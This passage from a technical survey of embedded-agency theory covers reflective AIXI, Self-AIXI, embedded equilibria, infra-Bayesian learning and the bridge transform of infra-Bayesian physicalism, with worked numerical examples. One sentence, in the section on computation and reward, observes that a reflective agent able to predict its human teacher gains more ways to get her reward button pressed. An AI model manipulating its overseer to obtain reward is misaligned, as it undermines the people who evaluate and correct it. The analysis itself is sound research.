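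The agent also needs to choose the best action. It can approximate the values $V^*(h\alpha)$ and $V^*(h\beta)$ of two actions after a history $h$ as closely as it likes, but no finite approximation can prove them equal. It therefore asks the oracle about a program that prints 1 with probability $(V^*(h\alpha) - V^*(h\beta) + 1)/2$. The oracle's answer identifies the better action if there is one, and any answer is acceptable if the values are equal. The optimal policy is thus as easy to compute as the hypotheses, provided that it may choose randomly at ties. With a limit-computable oracle, the policy is also limit-computable, unlike that of exact AIXI.

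Together these results restore realizability when the agent's world contains other agents as powerful as itself. A reflective AIXI's prior gives positive weight to an environment containing another reflective AIXI, and to one containing a Newcomb predictor that consults the oracle about the agent's own program. But the agent still treats its action as a free input. When it first faces such a predictor, it reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it takes both, as the predictor expected.

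### What a grain of truth guarantees

Leike and colleagues prove that mutually optimal policies exist and are limit-computable if the agents know the game and each other's strategies. For players who must learn each other's strategies in repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves, the 2016 paper treats convergence as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of strategies, and that it wrongly required players to know that the others are Bayesian. Their own paper supplies the missing proof and class. It shows that Bayesian players whose beliefs cover every strategy a program with the oracle can follow eventually play much as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. In matching pennies, players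 who care almost only about the current round end up showing each side about half the time.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing the game. The first, which wins on a match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, though either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. Neither tries, because under its prior, any departure from its routine would very likely end all future reward. Both priors give some weight to the truth, and both agents predict what actually happens more and more accurately, but they never learn what would happen if they acted differently.

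Thompson sampling avoids this trap by adding exploration. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. The weights must sum to exactly 1, or the draw may produce nothing. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this in any computable multi-agent environment, the probability that each is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. The agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist. However, the guarantee is for agents that explore more than is optimal under their own beliefs, and it covers only situations that actually arise in play.

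### The price of sharing an oracle

Several older theorems seem to rule out these results. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that adding tiny random amounts to the payoffs prevents convergence. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected payoff. After a random adjustment, one side almost certainly has a slightly higher expected payoff, so both players stop randomising. Then they either fail to predict each other or don't fully exploit their predictions.

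Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it can't include adjustments by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that don't finish, which shifts the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides worth exactly the same. This escapes the theorem, but it makes the result less convincing as an account of how separate reasoners reach an equilibrium, because the oracle they all consult has already adjusted their beliefs to fit each other.

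They acknowledge that it is hard to see how to justify the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. Members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might come close to sharing one. The assumption is much more natural for a single agent predicting itself. Such an agent can use the oracle even if the real world contains nothing like it, because its hypotheses include every computable environment whichever oracle it has.

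### An agent unsure of its own policy

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of AIXI's planning with self-prediction. Their model is partly inspired by programs such as MuZero, which search through possible moves and train a network to predict the moves the search selects. The agent, called Self-AIXI, has AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies. It updates $\zeta$ by observing its own actions, as if it were watching somebody else. Its rule is

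$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{a_t} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a_t),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a_t)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a_t$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximisation at every future step, and this one has a single maximisation over the current action.

Suppose an agent plays rounds of two moves and receives a reward at the end of each round. Opening with left gives a reward of 4 whatever the second move is. Opening with right gives 10 if the second move is also right and 0 if it is left. Once AIXI knows these rules, it plans both moves and gets 10. Self-AIXI has to predict its second move. If it assigns right a probability of 0.5, it values opening with right at 5, which is more than 4, so it opens with right. At the second move it compares 10 with 0 and chooses right again. Its self-model learns from this, and in later rounds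 the value of opening with right climbs towards 10. The agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step, learns to predict the improved behaviour, and then improves on that.

Catt and colleagues' main theorem states that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI shrinks to zero, with both policies valued under the mixture $\xi$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{for every environment } \mu \text{ in the class.}$$

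Here $V^*_{\xi}$ is the value of AIXI's policy, and the expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian mixture over policies learns to predict any policy it contains. Once the agent predicts itself accurately, its single maximisation can no longer improve much on the policy it predicts. If changing one action cannot improve a policy, that policy is usually close to optimal.

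The theorem assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is one of the policies in $\zeta$ and that this policy is what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". The second condition limits how much larger the agent's shortfall from AIXI can be after an action it doesn't take than after the one it does. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. To show that Self-AIXI also earns as much as AIXI would in the true environment, they further assume that $\xi$ correctly predicts what would happen if AIXI took over.

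The example shows what the second assumption excludes. Suppose Self-AIXI gives right a probability of only 0.3 at the second move, and discounts the future so steeply that only the current round matters. Opening with right is then worth 3, so it opens with left and gets 4. It never reaches the decision that would correct its self-model, and it gets 4 forever. Its own policy can be in $\zeta$ all this time, because the policy that would choose right at the second move and the one that would choose left have predicted the same actions so far. (A more patient agent has more reason to find out.)

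Wyeth and colleagues find gaps in the argument for convergence, and use reflective oracles to meet the first assumption. If $\zeta$ covers every policy that a program with the oracle can follow, it includes Self-AIXI's own policy. They don't address the second assumption. They call it slightly unnatural and say nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the need for this assumption by having Self-AIXI act randomly with small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and proposes a proof that the resulting agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the long run. In the example, the agent would sometimes choose right first by accident, choose right again, and correct its self-model.

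Random actions are a low-risk remedy in a game with many rounds, but they suit an embedded agent less well because it could drop the anvil on itself. Catt and colleagues avoid the strictest standards of long-run optimality, partly because agents that meet them are certain to die. Their experiments don't depend on these guarantees. A practical approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

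### Similar agents

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so it cannot use what it learns about its own behavior to predict other agents. In the two rooms, it presses A. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two mixtures into one. Their agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each describing the agent and its surroundings, including how any other agents learn. Joint AIXI has hypotheses of this kind too, but here the universes and the agents can all consult a reflective oracle, so the hypotheses include the universe that the agents actually produce. The agents can then learn to predict themselves and each other consistently, without an endless chain of simulations.

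Nash equilibrium is no longer the right standard of stable behaviour, since an agent's choice can now be evidence about other agents. It assumes that a player can change its own strategy while everyone else's stays the same, which is false of copies. Meulemans and colleagues define two replacements. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is the best response given the actual similarities between the agents. They prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if the agents have a grain of truth.

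That theorem permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an agent in one of the two rooms assigns probability $p$ to the other agent pressing the same button. Pressing A is worth $1 + 3(1-p)$ dollars and pressing B is worth $3p$, so B is better only if $p$ is above 2/3. Under a simplicity prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, but this may be far too little to raise $p$ above 2/3. An agent that knows it faces an exact copy has $p = 1$ and presses B. It doesn't need to be able to read the other agent's code, an ability that many earlier proposals for cooperation between similar programs assumed.

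Experience doesn't always correct an estimate that is too low. Suppose two exact copies have pressed A in every round so far. Each is now sure that if it presses A, the other will too, but thinks that if it pressed B, there is only a 1 in 5 chance that the other would do the same. Each therefore expects $1 from A and $0.60 from B, so both keep pressing A and see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. This fits the description of a subjective embedded equilibrium, but it isn't an embedded equilibrium, because if one copy had pressed B, the other would have too, and each would have earned $3. The actions the agents settle on can therefore depend on how similar they initially believed they were, much as the outcome in matching pennies depended on the players' priors.

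### Computation, damage and reward

None of these agents could run on a machine inside its own world. The search for a reflective oracle gives provisional answers that improve with time, but nobody can calculate how long an answer will take to settle, and none of the formulas penalises time spent thinking. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a reflective oracle might still serve as an idealised model of how people stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, since limited minds have to stop somewhere. Realizability here requires an agent powerful enough to consider every possible world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead starts from an agent that can't do this and gives it set-valued beliefs.

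A reflective oracle answers questions about programs but not about the processor running them. Reflective AIXI can model a world in which an anvil destroys *another* agent's computer, but it plans its own future as AIXI does, by maximising at every step. Self-AIXI does rather better, because if radiation has scrambled its actions in one room of a nuclear site, its self-model can learn to expect this, which gives the agent a reason to stay outside. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every recorded action came from the agent's own rule. If Self-AIXI did converge to AIXI there, it would enter the room. The universes that Meulemans and colleagues consider can in principle include the physical process that produces the agent's actions, and so its failure too. Whether the agent takes this into account depends on how it plans, and they allow both planning as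 AIXI does and learning from predictions as Self-AIXI does.

Reward is still part of the percept in reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI, and an agent's hypotheses still have to pick out its own percepts from everything else that happens in a world. A better model of other minds doesn't make the agent care whether the room is clean. AIXI can't fully understand the teacher with the reward button if she is as clever as AIXI. A reflective agent can predict her, which gives it more ways to get the button pressed.

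## Beliefs of an agent smaller than its world

Kosoy said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that an embedded agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. She considers reflective oracles a fragile workaround because agents have to agree on one in advance. In infra-Bayesianism, the theory of belief that she and Appel developed, a hypothesis can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies such beliefs to an embedded agent.

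### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even bit is 0 and the odd bits may follow no computable rule. Each of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses assigns computable probabilities to all the bits, so the agent is certain from the start, perhaps wrongly, that some computable process, which may be random, produces the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which every even bit is 0 with probability 1. The agent assigns no weights within this set, so it has no opinion about the odd bits. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds.

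Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set. Kosoy replied that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about bits the agent knows nothing about. These predictions aren't always harmful, since a normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor learns the even bits. But *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* argues that this result should be obvious rather than hard to prove. People, for example, learn that a hot stove burns without a theory of everything else.

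An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior, but over sets. One set might fix the even bits, another the odd bits, and a third only the relation between neighbouring bits. If the real world fits one of these sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

### A bet on a coin

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet costs it 1 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The expected loss is between 0.3 and 0.6, and an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates the bet by the worst case, 0.6, so it would rather accept a sure loss of 0.5. A Bayesian agent has to choose a single probability. If it chooses 0.45, the middle of the interval, it expects to lose 0.45 and prefers the bet to the sure loss.

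The worst-case rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, cite Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived it from axioms about preferences in 1989. They also credit Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief. (A convex set contains every average of its members.)

Worst-case evaluation gives an agent a reason to hedge. The opposite bet, which loses 1 on tails, has a worst-case expected loss of 0.7. If the agent tosses its own fair coin to choose between the two bets, its expected loss is 0.5, whatever the first coin's chance of heads. Each bet alone is worse than a sure loss of 0.5, but the mixture is just as good. A Bayesian never gains by mixing options in this way.

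The prior makes the agent less pessimistic than the rule alone would. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 and to the precise hypothesis that heads has probability 0.2. The bet's value is the average of the two worst cases, (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, and the agent takes it. Kosoy points out that one can also merge the hypotheses into a single set by picking a member of each and averaging. Here that gives the interval from 0.25 to 0.4, whose worst case is again 0.4.

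The agent gains a guarantee that doesn't depend on choosing a number inside the interval. If it declines the bet, it loses 0.5 per round, even if somebody swaps the coin before every toss, while the Bayesian could lose 0.6. But if the chance of heads is always 0.3, the agent loses 0.2 more per round by declining than it would by betting.

### What a learner can guarantee

So far the agent knows the true interval. Infra-Bayesian learning theory is about agents that have to discover which set is true, and its results concern ordinary Cartesian agents. Kosoy and Pathak describe the basic game. An adversary secretly picks a hypothesis $h^*$ from a known class. In each of $T$ rounds the learner picks an action $x_t$, the adversary picks any distribution from the set $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it and receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$. The learner's regret is

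$$R_T := T V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t, y_t)\Big], \qquad V^* := \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

$V^*$ is the most that someone who knew $h^*$, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee per round. This is a lower standard than matching the best action for the actual environment, which may be too complicated to learn.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some learner's average regret shrinks to zero under every hypothesis in the class. *Performance guarantees* proves this for "infra-bandits", in which each action has its own fixed set of distributions. The learner plays the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. If an action guarantees 0.4 on average, its average reward can't stay below 0.4 for long, so the learner ends up playing either that action or one that has done at least as well. Kosoy proved a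 similar result for worlds with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can always get from any state to any other. That condition excludes traps, so the theory has no guarantee yet for an agent that can die. If moving left first leads to permanent reward and moving right first leads to permanent ruin under one hypothesis, and another hypothesis reverses them, no learner can do well under both.

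A low-regret learner can do better than its pessimism suggests. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) note that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the coin's chance of heads is always 0.4, then "between 0.3 and 0.6" and "between 0.35 and 0.45" are both true. A learner with low regret under both does about as well as the narrower one guarantees, which is an expected loss of at most 0.45 per round.

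Learning with sets also allows an error that can't occur with precise hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the actual average is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never conflicts with the hypothesis, but it is too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy's learner makes its predictions through an imitation prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market's reward prediction is too high. The market sets odds that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely and both kinds of error stay small.

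With this method, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ in two settings. The first is robust linear bandits, in which linear constraints link each action to its possible outcomes. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced this setting with a regret bound proportional to the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class, and Appel and Kosoy improved the bound to be proportional to the dimension itself. The second is a multi-step problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, where regret over $T$ episodes is at most about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret of $\sqrt T$ over a million rounds is 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

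These learners may need an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak give the first learner for linear robust bandits that runs in polynomial time and still has regret of about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. It stores an ellipsoid containing the combinations of actions and average outcomes that seem possible. To choose an action, it adds to the reward a penalty for outcomes that don't fit the ellipsoid, then picks the action with the best worst case. When the observed averages fit badly enough, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement is substantial, so only about $\log T$ can occur.

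The result requires the sets of actions and outcomes to be balls. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (the shape of all probability distributions over a finite list), even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Kosoy and Pathak conclude that their case is at the edge of what is tractable. This is a serious limit on a theory that starts from the agent being small, because an embedded agent needs beliefs it has the resources to compute with.

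### When things go better than the worst case

The main criticism in *Performance guarantees* is that an agent prepared for the worst may behave foolishly when things go well. It describes an agent that avoids stoves because it knows they burn, and believes an evil deity controls everything it can't model. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. An evil deity wouldn't allow this, so none of the agent's hypotheses fits, and it no longer has a reason not to touch the stove.

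For example, suppose an agent loses 3 points on each day of bad weather and 1 point on each day it touches the stove. All its hypotheses are infra-bandits, which can bound the chance of bad weather but can't describe patterns over time. Its policy is to touch the stove every day, but only while good and bad days strictly alternate. An adversary with full control of the weather has no reason to exploit this flaw, because alternating gives the agent an average loss of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 a day, while constant bad weather gives it a loss of 3. An adversary with less control can't keep the pattern up for long. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, but in a world where the weather always alternates, the agent burns its hand every day.

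Better hypotheses remove this flaw, even if they aren't exact. Suppose bad weather comes on days whose number is not divisible by any square larger than 1, which is about 61 per cent of days. The agent may have no hypothesis for this rule, but it may have one under which days divisible by 4 or 9 are always good and other days can be good or bad. Under that hypothesis, an adversary who controls the weather can cause an average loss of at most 2 a day. The actual pattern causes a loss of only 1.82, but if it also makes the agent touch the stove, the total is 2.82. A policy with this flaw would therefore have high regret, so the agent can't follow it.

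Nobody knows how many such hypotheses an agent would need for the real world. One proposal is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. *Performance guarantees* replies that a limit on the average over any fixed number of days fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would depend on how the agent discounts the future, and learnability fails if hypotheses may refer to that discounting. The paper calls the present guarantees "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. That seems fair, since the theorems bound the loss under hypotheses the agent has, but guarantee little in worlds that fit those hypotheses only very loosely.

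### A first implementation

In the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent with these beliefs. As a check, they first gave it a single precise belief in four two-armed bandits, where it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

They then gave it two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards, because an adversary could lower arm 1's chances once the agent switched. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that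 a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose arm 2. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that a Bayesian with a sensible prior would do worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

The most informative test has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for the order of the arms and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the action with the highest expected reward:

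| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a well-informed Bayesian in risky worlds and does far better than a badly misinformed one. In safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times and earned about 30 when it could have earned 70.

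The regrets also imply that each pull of the trapped arm has about a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, an average loss of 10. An agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward should therefore avoid the trapped arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent, since 0.04 × 10 equals the arm's advantage of 0.4. A Bayesian that began with a 10 per cent probability of risk would have been cautious too. The large difference in the table comes from a prior that was wrong and very confident.

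Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held 1 dollar, and the opaque box held 10 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is optimal. But it had been given the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider.

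Kosoy's treatment of Newcomb's problem uses Knightian uncertainty. The agent treats the prediction as unknown, but assumes that a false prediction would lead to infinite reward. No observation contradicts this, because the predictor is never wrong. A false prediction therefore can't be the worst case, so taking one box guarantees 10 dollars and taking both guarantees only 1. The method fails in some cases where a prediction concerns a situation that never arises, unless the agent or the predictor sometimes acts at random.

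The implementation handles only stateless problems with a finite number of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues report that its regret still grows in proportion to time. Its agents are also Cartesian and have no beliefs about which programs the world runs, so the experiments test infra-Bayesian beliefs but not physicalism.

### Why probabilities may add up to less than 1

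An agent can make a plan using a set of distributions, but revising the set after an observation is harder. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and if it is yellow, the agent wins a prize. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and wins the prize if it guesses the colour correctly. Planning in advance to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while planning to guess red guarantees a probability of only 1/3, so the agent plans to guess black.

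Now suppose the agent hears "not yellow" and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The urn may contain no black balls, so guessing black is now worth 0 in the worst case. Guessing red is worth 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent abandons its plan to guess black. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by keeping two quantities that Bayes' rule discards. The first is the probability each distribution gave to the observation, which becomes that distribution's total instead of 1. The second is the value of the branch that didn't happen, which is added as a constant. If yellow had probability $y$, guessing black is worth $(2/3 - y) + y = 2/3$, while guessing red is worth $1/3 + y$, which may be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

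The 2021 physicalist formalism uses losses instead of rewards, which allows a simpler object without the constant. A *contribution* on a finite set $X$ assigns each element a number $\theta(x) \geq 0$, with a total of at most 1. The missing part counts as a loss of zero, as if the agent had received the best possible outcome with that probability. An *ultradistribution* $\Theta$ is a set of contributions with four properties:

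- It is closed, so it contains its own limits.
- It is convex.
- It is downward closed: if it contains a contribution, it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger.
- At least one member has a total of exactly 1.

The expectation of a loss $f$ is the highest that any member gives:

$$\Theta(f) := \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x) f(x).$$

For the coin, the ultradistribution contains all pairs $(h, t)$ of numbers assigned to heads and tails with $h \le 0.6$, $t \le 0.7$ and $h + t \le 1$. A loss of 1 on heads has expectation 0.6, as before. The pairs with totals below 1 never change the maximum expected loss if losses can't be negative.

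These pairs matter when the agent restricts its belief to an event. If it keeps only the contributions that assign nothing to tails, the pairs $(h, 0)$ with $h \le 0.6$ remain, so the upper bound on the probability of heads is still 0.6. If the set had contained only full distributions, nothing would have remained, because none of them gives heads probability 1. A physicalist agent uses such restrictions to compare policies.

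### Beliefs about programs and physical states

An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about mathematics. It may not know the output of a program it has no time to run, even though that output is already determined. Kosoy and Appel treat this uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about the physical world. Let $R$ be a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program, and $\Gamma = \Sigma^R$ is the set of all such assignments. Two programs that can each print 0 or 1 give four computational universes, only one of which is correct.

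Let $\Phi$ be a finite set of physical states. A physicalist hypothesis is an ultradistribution over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state, written

$$\Theta \in \Box(\Gamma \times \Phi),$$

where $\Box$ stands for the set of all ultradistributions. The agent has a prior over such hypotheses, and each hypothesis may have its own $\Phi$. One might describe a room by its furniture and another by its atoms, but both refer to the same programs.

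Suppose a computer runs a program $P$ and switches on a lamp, not quite reliably, if $P$ prints 1. The agent is also uncertain about another program, $Q$, which has no connection to the lamp. Its hypothesis gives these probabilities:

| Computational universe | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ prints 0, $Q$ prints 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $P$ prints 0, $Q$ prints 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $P$ prints 1, $Q$ prints 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
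| $P$ prints 1, $Q$ prints 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which row is correct. Its ultradistribution contains every distribution that divides the probability among the four rows and then splits each row's share as in the table, along with all smaller contributions. If the loss is 1 when the lamp is off, its expectation is 0.8, which comes from the rows in which $P$ prints 0.

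If the agent sees that the lamp is on and restricts its belief accordingly, the rows in which $P$ prints 1 keep a weight of up to 0.9, and the other rows keep at most 0.2. The lamp is therefore evidence about $P$ but not about $Q$, because changing $Q$'s output never changes the numbers in the table. If the agent had proved that $Q$ always prints the opposite of $P$, the top and bottom rows would drop out, and the lamp would be evidence about both programs, although the computer runs only one of them.

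The set $R$ must also contain programs that compute the agent's own action after each possible history. A hypothesis can then make the position of a robot's arm depend on these programs' outputs, just as the lamp depends on $P$, so it doesn't need the agent's actions as an input from outside the world. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform uses the same kind of dependence to determine which programs the physical world runs.

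## The bridge transform and the computations a world runs

A physicalist hypothesis links the outputs of programs to physical states, but it doesn't list the programs that the world runs. The agent needs such a list because both its values and its place in the world depend on which computations take place. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform derives the list from the hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained the idea to Filan in words, by comparing what the physical world would be like if a program printed 0 with what it would be like if the program printed 1. If the two have nothing in common, the world certainly runs the program. If they are the same, there is no evidence that it does. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap gives a probability that it does.

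A computation that passes this test is realized, whether or not a computer runs it. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, typing 7 × 9 into a working calculator realizes the computation, as does working it out in one's head or arranging 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

### What the physical state leaves open

A physicalist hypothesis is about pairs of a computational universe $y$ and a physical state $x$. The bridge transform adds a third component, a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that are indistinguishable given the physical state. This set always includes $y$. If a program has the same output in every universe in $\alpha$, the physical state fixes that output and the program is realized.

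Suppose there are two programs, $P$ and $Q$, which each print 0 or 1. Write a computational universe as two digits, with the output of $P$ first. If $P$ prints 1 and $Q$ prints 0, the true universe is 10, and $\alpha$ could be any of these sets:

| $\alpha$ | What the physical state fixes |
|---|---|
| {10} | both outputs, so both programs are realized |
| {10, 11} | the output of $P$ only |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | nothing, so neither program is realized |
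| {10, 01} | that the outputs differ, but not what either program prints |

The last row shows why Kosoy and Appel use a set of universes rather than a list of running programs. The physical state contains a fact about the two programs together but realizes neither one. A program with three possible outputs can also be partly realized if the physical state rules out only one of them.

A computational universe assigns an output even to programs that never stop and so have none. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because no physical evidence can ever bear on the invented output and the agent stays uncertain about it.

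### Swapping one universe for another

Write $2^\Gamma$ for the set of all subsets of $\Gamma$, and $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ for the set of pairs $(y, \alpha)$ in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$. The bridge transform of a hypothesis $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is the set of all contributions $\theta$ on $\Gamma \times 2^\Gamma \times \Phi$ that meet two conditions:

$$\text{(1)}\quad \operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \times \Phi$$

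$$\text{(2)}\quad \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s \times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta \quad\text{for every function } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma$$

The first condition requires $\theta$ to give weight only to triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ in which $y$ is in $\alpha$. The true universe can't be 3 if the physical state allows only 1 and 2.

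The second condition is easiest to read from right to left. The function $s$ replaces each computational universe $y$ with another one, $s(y)$, and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ alone. The symbol $\chi$ then discards every triple whose new universe lies outside its $\alpha$. The projection $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$ from the remaining triples, which leaves weights on pairs of a universe and a physical state. Those weights must be a contribution that the original hypothesis already contains. If the physical state doesn't distinguish between the members of $\alpha$, swapping one for another must never produce a contribution the hypothesis excludes.

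For example, suppose a program prints 1, 2 or 3. Under the hypothesis, a lamp may be off whatever the program prints, but it can be on only if the program prints 1 or 2. When the lamp is on, the set {1, 2} passes the test, because the hypothesis allows the lamp to be on with either output. The set {1, 2, 3} fails, because swapping in 3 gives a lamp that is on while the program prints 3, which the hypothesis rules out.

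Kosoy and Appel offer this reading as an intuition but say it isn't what led them to the definition. They justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, so those properties matter more to the argument than they usually would.

### One program and two lights

Probabilities make the test more interesting. A box has a light that glows red or green, depending partly on a program that prints 0 or 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, and its hypothesis gives the colours these probabilities:

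| Output | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

One box that fits this table tosses a fair coin. On heads, it glows red with probability 0.4 without running the program. On tails, it runs the program and glows red if the output is 0 and green if it is 1. The light is therefore red with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if the output is 1. This box runs the program half the time. No box that runs it less often can match the table, because its probabilities of red for the two outputs would differ by less than 0.5.

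The total variation distance measures how far apart the rows are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. Writing $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ for the two rows, and $U$ for the event that the program is unrealized, Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6 states that

$$\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)(\chi_U) = 1 - d_{TV}\big(\phi(0), \phi(1)\big).$$

The left side is the highest probability that any member of the transform gives to $U$. In this example it is 0.5.

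*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves the formula by splitting the first row of the table into the part that it shares with the second row and the part that it doesn't. When the output is 0, the split looks like this:

| Output | $\alpha$ | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} | 0.5 | 0 |

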